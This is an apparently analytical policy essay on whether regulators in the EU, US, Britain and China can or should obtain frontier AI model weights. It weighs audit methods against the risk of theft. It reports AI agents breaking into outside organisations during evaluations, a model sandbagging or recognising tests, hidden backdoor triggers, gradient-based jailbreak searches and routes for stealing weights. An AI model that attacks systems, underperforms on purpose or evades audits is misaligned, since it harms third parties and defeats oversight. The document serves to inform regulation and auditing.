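Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to volunteer access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The first formal information requests went out in August. Mondaq gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. The 24th is more likely because it was a Monday, the 29th was a Saturday, and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but according to Mondaq, a developer that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101.

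One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither set required access to weights.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. It had already judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. That judgement could be a step towards an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act, because insufficient information is one of the grounds for an evaluation. However, legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents.

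By early December 2026, no decision ordering model access under Article 92 was publicly known. The AI Office was still working out what good access should involve. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop, planned for January 2027, on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions about what access these evaluators should have, for how long, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work. The Commission would have to answer similar questions in its first access decision.

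### The American bill

The strongest proposal in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part. On request, they would have to provide any materials the programme needed, which might include code, training data, weights and details of the training.

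A duty to "provide" weights most naturally means handing over a copy, so the bill is clearer on custody than the European regulation. A developer could still argue that the programme didn't need the weights if the department could run the same tests through an API, and the bill doesn't specify who would decide. It provides for classified testing but has no rules on how the department should store the weights or when it should delete them.

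The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in EU law. Mistral Large 4, which probably took about 10^25, would fall well short. To check whether a model exceeds the threshold, the department would need its training records, but the bill obliges only developers above the threshold to supply them, so a company that claimed to be just below it could refuse. Congress could fix this by requiring every developer near the threshold to report its training compute.

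A developer that failed to comply could not deploy its model in the United States and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no stated maximum. A year-long violation would cost at least $365 million. For a company with billions in revenue, the deployment ban would probably matter more than the fine.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies and campaigns on the risk that AI could destroy humanity, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). But it regrets that the bill doesn't require disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses one internally. The gap may be slightly smaller than this suggests, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to begin a sufficiently large training run, and developers must provide materials on request even if they haven't deployed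 the model. Still, the department would have to know that an unreleased model existed before it could ask for it, and the bill doesn't require companies to announce one.

The department would have 90 days and no new money to set up the programme. Its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it is better placed than most agencies to run a leading model itself. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

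### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and a June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a co-sponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) says her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but the industry's opposition might still stop it.

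In September, after the agent break-ins, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). No vote is known to have followed.

Senate leaders were discussing a different bill at the time. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it would have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, but the article does not mention weights. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

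The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and S. 2938 will lapse unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, in which Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

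A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, may have better prospects. It was introduced in the House in June 2026 and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists no duty to hand over weights among the bill's provisions.

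Congressional committees can also subpoena documents without a new law, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic chairs have promised many investigations of technology companies. A committee might try to subpoena a weight file, but none is known to have tried. Most committees would learn more from internal emails and test reports than from the weights.

### Voluntary access in the United States

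Without a law of this kind, the federal government depends on companies' cooperation. The American testing institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, for access to major new models before and after release. This access lets it test a model without holding the weights. The only models the institute is known to have run itself are open-weight models.

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The August testing framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered weights. A House draft from June would give the institute a basis in law and $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, but its standards for industry would remain voluntary.

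The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor could examine the weights if the company allowed it, but AP describes no right for the government or anyone else to access them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

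### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require reports or audits from developers of the most advanced models. None of these laws is known to expressly allow a state agency to demand weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 mentions model weights, but as something for the developer to protect. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state, including unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Illinois uses audits, which could involve work on the weights, but an auditor's report doesn't give the state the weights themselves.

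These laws may not last in their present form. The House draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, though they could still regulate models after deployment. If Congress passed it without adding a federal power to demand access, developers would face fewer state duties and public auditors would still rely on developers to grant access voluntarily.

### Britain and China

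Britain's AISI has no legal powers, but it has often done better than regulators that do. In May 2026, while the Commission was still meeting Anthropic about Mythos, AISI was the only public body in Europe known to have tested the model directly. Companies cooperate more readily with an institute that cannot fine them, and AISI's experience made its results useful to developers. But AISI is not known to have gained access to the weights of a closed model.

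China's rules are compulsory but don't mention weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain its training data and how its algorithm works, and give them "necessary" technical and data support.

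That last duty is probably broad enough for an official to use it to ask for weights. No public case is known, but Chinese regulators disclose little about their inspections. They often do not need to ask, because companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models.

The table compares these arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Public body | Legal basis | Are weights named? | Is access compulsory? | Has it been used? |
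|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Yes | Yes | No access decision publicly known |
| US Department of Energy | S. 2938, a bill | Yes | It would be | No, the bill has not passed |
| US testing institute | Agreements, the June 2026 order and the August framework | Not in any known text | No | Yes, for tests, with no known handover of secret weights |
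| None (company auditors) | September 2026 accord | Not in AP's account | No | No audit of weights publicly known |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | State laws on reports or audits | In California, as something to protect | Reports or audits are, but not access to weights | No express power over weights to use |
| AISI | Agreements with developers | Not in any known text | No | Yes, for tests, with no known handover of secret weights |
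| Chinese regulators | Interim Measures of 2023 | No | Yes, in general terms | No public case involving weights |

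## The argument for giving public bodies access to weights

The case for access rests on three premises:

1. Regulators have to answer some questions that they cannot answer through an API.
2. A developer that controls an auditor's access can influence the result.
3. A public body should not depend on a developer's goodwill.

Even if all three claims are true, they support different conclusions. The limits of API testing are a reason to look inside a model, but not necessarily to hold a copy of it. A developer's influence over testing is a reason to test where the developer can't interfere. If developers can't be relied on to cooperate voluntarily, that is a reason to give public bodies a legal power to demand access, whether to the weights or in some other form.

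### What queries can and cannot establish

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with a limited number of queries can show that a model sometimes fails, but not that it never does. If a model misbehaves on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that N random queries all miss the problem is

(1 − q)^N.

If one query in a thousand triggers a behaviour, a test of 3,000 queries will miss it about 5% of the time. If only one in a billion does, perhaps because the behaviour needs a code word, the test will almost always miss it.

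An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently. Suppose the auditor adds 20 tokens to a dangerous request and looks for a combination that makes the model comply. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 2.6 million ways to change just one of the 20. Through an API, the auditor would have to try them one by one. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every change, so the auditor can test the most promising ones and repeat. The result often looks like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

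Searches of this kind on open models produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. This shows that the method is powerful, but also that an auditor can use it to some extent without a closed model's weights. If an attack found on an open model fails on the closed one, however, the auditor learns little, because a search on the closed model itself might have succeeded.

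Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to give better evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a probe could not tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's views. The reasoning is sound, but a modern model would rarely pass the test. It can repeat a political view that the user has stated, so its activations must contain that information. AuditBench also reports that the best tool for finding hidden behaviours was a black-box one.

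Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, emphasize querying the model. They note that the same training data and methods can produce models that behave differently, so only access to the finished model gives firm evidence about it. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting its parts. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. It exposes few trade secrets, costs relatively little to repeat, and allows the same test on models with different designs.

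The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough, and Casper and colleagues still want auditors to query models. Their disagreement comes largely from the kind of rule the auditor has to check.

Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. In their notation, a model f complies with a rule if g(f) ≤ 0. A simple fairness rule might be:

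g(f) = |selection rate for group 1 − selection rate for group 2| − η, where η is the largest gap allowed.

The auditor can test whether the gap in selection rates between two groups exceeds what a rule allows without looking inside the tool. Suppose the auditor submits 2,000 applications from each group, and the tool selects 30% of one and 24% of the other. The gap is six percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the rule allows a gap of two points, the observed gap exceeds the limit by nearly three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the true gap were within the limit.

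Other rules concern the worst case:

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, taken over every input x that the rule covers, where ℓ measures the harm of an answer.

Under this kind of rule, a single input can put the model in breach, and random sampling may never find that input. Regulators investigating systemic risks are often concerned with such rules, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument in those cases.

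Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who could misreport their preferences during an audit. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and a provider can send an auditor's questions to a different model. Cen and Alur leave preventing manipulation to future work.

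The clearest case for access to weights, though neither paper emphasises it, is when a regulator suspects that one model derives from another. Comparing the weights tests this with a known error rate, while comparing the models' answers can identify the wrong parent model.

### How a developer can influence an audit

A developer can weaken an audit without lying, by limiting the number of queries, leaving its filters on, or providing the model only a few days before release. An auditor looking for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, that takes 30 days, slightly longer than the 20 business days in the Code of Practice.

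The developer can also learn what the auditor is testing. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

These risks are among the reasons the Future of Life Institute supported the broad wording of the EU's draft regulation in April 2026. In the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the inclusion of weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. He argued that API testing alone would miss some systemic risks, and that listing these forms of access explicitly would make long legal battles over the Commission's powers less likely.

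Uuk's main example is an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR reported in April 2025 that the evaluation was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. But a developer can provide a model's written reasoning through an API, and Charnock and colleagues include it in their lowest level of access. The example therefore supports giving evaluators more access than METR had, but not necessarily access to the weights.

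Uuk also asked for access to models both with and without their safeguards, and for evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk. As with higher query limits, a regulator can impose these conditions while the weights stay with the developer.

Stopping a developer from watching the tests is harder. Uuk supported the Commission's power to have logging turned off. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) opposed it, because developers use logs to detect intruders and the AI Act requires them to protect their most capable models. The trade association suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments instead.

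Both sides' concerns are reasonable, and narrower logging would meet most of them. The developer could record who connected and how much data left the system, but not the auditor's questions or the model's answers. If the auditor doesn't trust the developer to keep to those limits, a trusted third party could run the machines. Custody of the weights would also solve the problem, but it would create a much larger security risk.

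### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Commission

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, but not to any EU body.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, as the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 11 May. He said it was too early to speculate about access to Anthropic's Mythos and, according to The Decoder, avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for it. tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reports that the Commission's meetings with Anthropic had not yet included concrete talks on access, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic had refused a request by then.

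That month, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

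At the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. But Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, and that the EU had been in talks with Washington.

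The EU also had to prepare for access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks as saying that "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access" still had to be put in place.

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after it agreed in principle to provide access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that by then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity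 agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

The episode supports the premise about goodwill. One company offered access and another took months, and neither timetable depended on how dangerous the model was. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell how well its results will apply to other versions.

A legal power might not have been faster. The tests would still have needed a secure set-up in Europe and, if Mint's report is right, American permission. The Commission is not known to have ordered access under Article 92, although The Next Web presents the tests as an early example of the AI Act at work. The prospect of that power may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but the Commission has not said so.

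Nothing in the public accounts suggests that ENISA received weights or needed them. It wanted to know how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and evaluators can usually test that through an API with the right settings. The episode is therefore a good argument for compulsory access, but not for access to weights in particular.

Developers have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in November that the Commission had learned of some from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Access to weights would not tell regulators about these incidents, because weights contain no record of what a model has done. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*).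 A regulator investigating such an incident should ask for activity logs.

### Whether API access should come first

CCIA Europe argues that the Commission should start with documents, use an API if these are not enough, and treat deeper access as a last resort. It points out that the AI Act limits the AI Office to data that are "strictly necessary" for its work. It also argues that employee-level access goes far beyond the standards in similar EU laws.

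Tlaie and Farrell (2025) note in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires audits of the largest online platforms, with access to source code and all relevant data. This is a precedent for letting auditors look inside a company's systems, but not for giving them every kind of access that employees have.

According to Casper and colleagues, Google made a similar argument when it lobbied on the AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Google was probably right about measuring an average error rate, but a regulator may have to check more than performance.

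CCIA Europe is right that most investigations should begin with documents. Training records are more useful than weights for most questions about data, and they are far less dangerous to share. But a fixed order of investigative steps would sometimes make a regulator run tests that could not answer its question. If company A accuses company B of fine-tuning a stolen copy of its model, several weeks of queries to B's API would delay the comparison of the two models' weights that could settle the matter. Delays are harmful when developers replace their models every few months.

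A better rule would require the Commission to request the least intrusive access that would let it answer its question, and to explain why less access would not be enough. This would be consistent with the Act's limit on unnecessary data.

### Staff and machines

A regulator may have the right to inspect weights but lack the people and hardware to do it. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. That team has to supervise the whole industry, and probably only some of its members know how to study a model's activations.

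Hardware is the smaller problem. At $3 an hour per accelerator, running Mistral Large 4 for four weeks would cost about $54,000, and fine-tuning all its weights for the same period would cost about $420,000. The Commission could afford either for an important case. But a leading closed model may be larger, and a regulator could not responsibly put its weights on ordinary rented machines. With supervised access, the developer could provide the hardware.

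Skilled people are scarcer. Uuk describes the pool of qualified evaluators as "very limited". He proposes that, until August 2028, evaluators should be able to come straight from AI developers, with no restrictions based on past jobs, provided they have no current ties. The risk is that the Commission might rely on people who recently worked for the companies under investigation. His proposed ban on working for developers for 12 months after an appointment would help, but might discourage good candidates.

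Tlaie and Farrell accept that the infrastructure for outside evaluations is incomplete, but argue that waiting would let weak auditing practices become the norm. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the most serious uses. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities itself, without relying on developers' statements.

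The capacity objection is a good reason to demand weights rarely, but not to give up the power to demand them. An agency that could never obtain weights would have little reason to hire people who can study them. The objection also applies little to the simplest inspections, since one competent engineer can read a header or compare two weight files. A search for hidden behaviour, by contrast, may take a specialist team weeks and still be inconclusive.

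### When an inspection finds nothing

Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it can increase public trust without good reason and reduce further scrutiny. Their warning is about black-box audits, but the danger may be greater with weights, because inspecting the weights sounds thorough even if the regulator only counted the parameters.

Cen and Alur compare audits with statistical tests. An auditor who presumes that a model complies can reject that presumption by finding enough evidence against it. Failing to find enough doesn't confirm that the model complies, since a weak test will find too little evidence against almost any model. The presumption also gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible.

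A regulator can reverse the presumption for some rules. Suppose a model may comply with fewer than 1% of requests for help with weapons, and the developer has to prove that it meets this limit. If the auditor draws 300 requests at random from an agreed collection and the model refuses all of them, the chance of this result for a model that complied 1% of the time would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

At the usual 5% significance level, the developer has proved its case for requests of that kind. It now has a reason to cooperate, because the auditor cannot run the test without access.

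The same approach would not work for hidden behaviour, because no existing inspection can prove that a model has no secret trigger. A law that presumed a trigger until the developer proved otherwise would keep every model off the market. The regulator can require a developer to run certain searches, but it should not describe a clean result as proof of safety.

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Uuk wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, because the draft regulation had no provision for this. A useful summary would also state what the methods could have missed. Otherwise, the public could easily mistake a check of a model's ancestry for a finding that the model is safe.

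### Which questions justify a demand for weights

The premise about APIs holds for only some audit questions. The table is based on the assumption that the regulator can set fair conditions for API access, including enough queries and the option to turn filters off.

| Question | Can API testing answer it? | Reason to seek access to weights | Is supervised access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the model? | No | To count the parameters | Yes, and the header may be enough |
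| Was it derived from another model? | Not reliably | To compare the two files | Yes, if the auditor can bring both together |
| What did the developer train it on? | Only in part | To check the developer's records if the API gives no token probabilities | Yes |
| What can it do as released? | Usually | To test in secret or without cooperation | Often, but not for classified tests |
| What could it do after fine-tuning? | Only if the API allows suitable training | To test the worst case | Yes, if the auditor can verify the training |
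| Does it hide any behaviour? | It may find some | To use additional methods, none of them conclusive | Yes, if the developer can't watch |
| Is it the model the public uses? | Only with a trusted reference | To provide that reference | Yes, with checks on the public servers |

The argument is strongest for tracing a model's ancestry and testing its ability after fine-tuning, because weights provide evidence that ordinary queries cannot. It is weaker for detecting hidden behaviour, since white-box tools have a mixed record, but a regulator with a serious suspicion should still be able to use them. A legal right to good API access would be enough for most tests of a released model's abilities.

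The premise about developer influence matters most when a regulator suspects deception or has to keep its questions secret. The regulator also has the best reason to ask for a copy of the weights in those cases. In most other cases, it needs to work on the weights but does not need its own copy.

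## The security objection

The main security objection to giving regulators model weights is that someone might steal them. A thief with the weight file has the whole model, can remove its safeguards, and can keep it indefinitely. Each extra copy creates another opportunity for theft, and public bodies attract skilled attackers. Critics conclude that giving a regulator custody of the weights raises the expected harm, even if its staff behave perfectly.

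A simple calculation shows how much depends on the regulator's security. Let p be the chance that a thief steals the developer's copy in a given year, and q the chance for the regulator's copy. If the two are independent, the chance that the thief gets at least one copy is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q(1 − p).

The regulator's copy adds q(1 − p) to the risk of theft. With invented yearly chances of 2% for theft from the developer (p) and 3% for theft from the regulator (q), the total rises from 2% to about 4.9%. If the regulator deletes its copy after four weeks, q falls to about 0.23% and the total to about 2.2%. The critics are right that an extra copy always adds some risk, since q is never zero. The dispute is over how large q is, how much harm a theft would do, and whether the inspection is worth the risk.

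### What a thief would gain

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard work on the subject. It points out that a thief who has a model's weights needs only the computing power to run it and a description of its design. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief might infer the design from the structure of the weights, although a few settings, such as the number of active experts, would take some guesswork.

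The thief would get the model without the developer's filters, and could often remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning.

A theft also cannot be undone. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Unauthorised use of a model is easier to stop when the weights stay on the developer's servers, as an incident in April 2026 shows. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems (The Next Web, 2026). Neither account mentions stolen weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by closing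 off access, which would not have stopped someone who had a copy of the weights.

The harm from a theft shrinks over time. Government testers estimate that the best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind closed ones, so after a year a thief might be able to download an equally good model for free. But a thief could do serious damage in a few months with a model that excels at finding security flaws.

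### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and sending in soldiers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. One is to find "additional (less secure) copies" of the data, and critics fear a regulator would create such a copy. RAND warns that a thief can use it even if the rest of the security is comprehensive.

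The report also defines five security levels (SLs), each of which includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
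| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about the lower security levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first revision of a proposed standard.

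METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied commits the developer to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves. AI Lab Watch, a critical commentary site, reports that Google DeepMind's policy recommends levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic says it has implemented a standard that should make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. Another commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop state attackers.

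Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' claims about security are accurate. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) says only that most developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. The report extends RAND's framework to the know-how behind AI models, which RAND considers harder to protect than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's heads, and lists 44 attack routes.

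A regulator that takes a copy should therefore aim for at least SL3, or a higher level if the developer can show that it meets one. It should also give very few people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought that a developer could not keep its weights secure unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, though others disagreed. By that standard, adding a dozen officials and outside experts would be a large increase.

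### Breaches of public bodies and evaluators

The European Commission, which has the clearest legal power to demand weights, suffered at least three breaches in 2026.

The first, on 30 January, affected the system that manages staff mobile devices. ITPro's *European Commission confirms hackers breached mobile management platform* reports that the attackers may have obtained some names and phone numbers, and that the Commission contained the incident and cleaned the system within nine hours. Days earlier, news had emerged of a breach at the Dutch data protection authority, another regulator that handles sensitive material.

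The second breach was larger. On 19 March, attackers stole a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, according to CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. They got it by tampering with Trivy, a security scanner the Commission had received through its normal software updates. The first alerts came five days later. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB uncompressed, from a service that hosts websites for up to 71 EU clients. On 28 March, an extortion group published the data, which included names, email addresses and some email content. The compressed data was more than five times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, but about 4% of the size of Mistral Large 4.

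The first signs of the third attack appeared on 22 October, and the Commission publicly confirmed the attack on 19 November. It reportedly disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). The Commission's spokesman initially said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff (Infosecurity Magazine, *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*, 2026). The Commission later confirmed that personal data had leaked from EU Academy, its online training platform. The spokesman said investigators were still working out the full extent (Antena 3, *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*).

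None of these attacks is known to have reached model weights or the AI Office's evaluation systems. A break-in at a web-hosting account is little evidence of how well the Commission would guard an isolated machine. The March attack is the most worrying of the three because it came through a trusted security tool, and the people setting up an evaluation machine might well install the same kind of tool.

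Attackers also target companies that work with AI developers. The Mythos incident in April involved a contractor. The campaign behind the Commission's March breach also hit Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists Mercor as the first confirmed victim and cites an estimate that the campaign affected more than 1,000 business software environments.

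In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's August report. Stealing a public model would do no harm, but companies also store private models on the platform. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

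The July incidents, which were not thefts of weights, raise a further problem that RAND's levels were not mainly designed to address. An evaluator who runs a model with strong hacking skills has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out, because a mistake in the set-up could let the model attack somebody else during a safety test.

Developers have had breaches too. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. No regulator is known to have held a secret weight file, so the absence of known losses is weak evidence that regulators would keep one safe. The public record supports the claim that public bodies are attractive targets, but it doesn't show whether they would guard weights better or worse than developers do.

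### How long it takes to steal a large model

The size of a leading model gives its defenders some help. Copying the 2.1 TB of Mistral Large 4 over a connection of one gigabit per second would take:

2.1 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,800 seconds, or 4 hours 40 minutes.

In the Commission's March breach, the first alerts came five days after the key was stolen. In that time, a thief copying data at about 1 gigabit per second could have copied the whole model about 25 times. A thief who first shrank the model to a 4-bit version of about 610 GB could copy it in 1 hour 21 minutes.

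If the hardware instead limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying the full model would take 194 days. In five days, a thief would get about 54 GB, or less than 3% of the model. RAND includes such hardware limits from SL4 upwards.

A limit this low would hardly affect an auditor who only reads the model's answers. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second is enough for roughly 31,000 tokens a second. But it would seriously hinder an auditor who wanted to take activations off site. Even in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, one list of 4,096 numbers from each of the 32 layers comes to about 262 KB per token, which would take about two seconds to transfer. The auditor would have to analyse the activations on site and take out only the results.

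RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused legitimate users little trouble, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt normal work. The case for limits is stronger for a regulator's copy than for a developer's, because the regulator doesn't have to serve millions of customers from the same machines.

### Custody duties and logs

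BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argues that the EU is contradicting itself (BSA, 2026). Regulators expect developers to keep tight control of their weights, and a demand for access would force them to give up some of that control. BSA adds that the demand would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or hostile aims.

A law can require a company to protect its model weights from theft and also to give inspectors access to them without contradicting itself. BSA's argument is stronger as a complaint that developers and the Commission are held to different standards. The AI Act requires developers to provide adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, but neither it nor the implementing regulation sets a specific standard for the Commission's copy of the weights. The Commission could answer the complaint by promising to protect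 any weights it takes at least as well as the developer does.

BSA asked the Commission to delete all references to third-party access to weights. This goes further than its security argument requires. BSA itself suggests "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody", in which evaluators could work on weights without taking a copy. The final regulation kept weights on the list.

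The industry also objected to the Commission's plan to let evaluators work without being recorded. The April draft would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" any logging that could track its access. BSA replied that a developer could not then verify that evaluators had used the access only for its stated purpose. CCIA Europe (2026) warned that by removing logs, developers might also break other rules, because data protection authorities and financial regulators may require the same logs.

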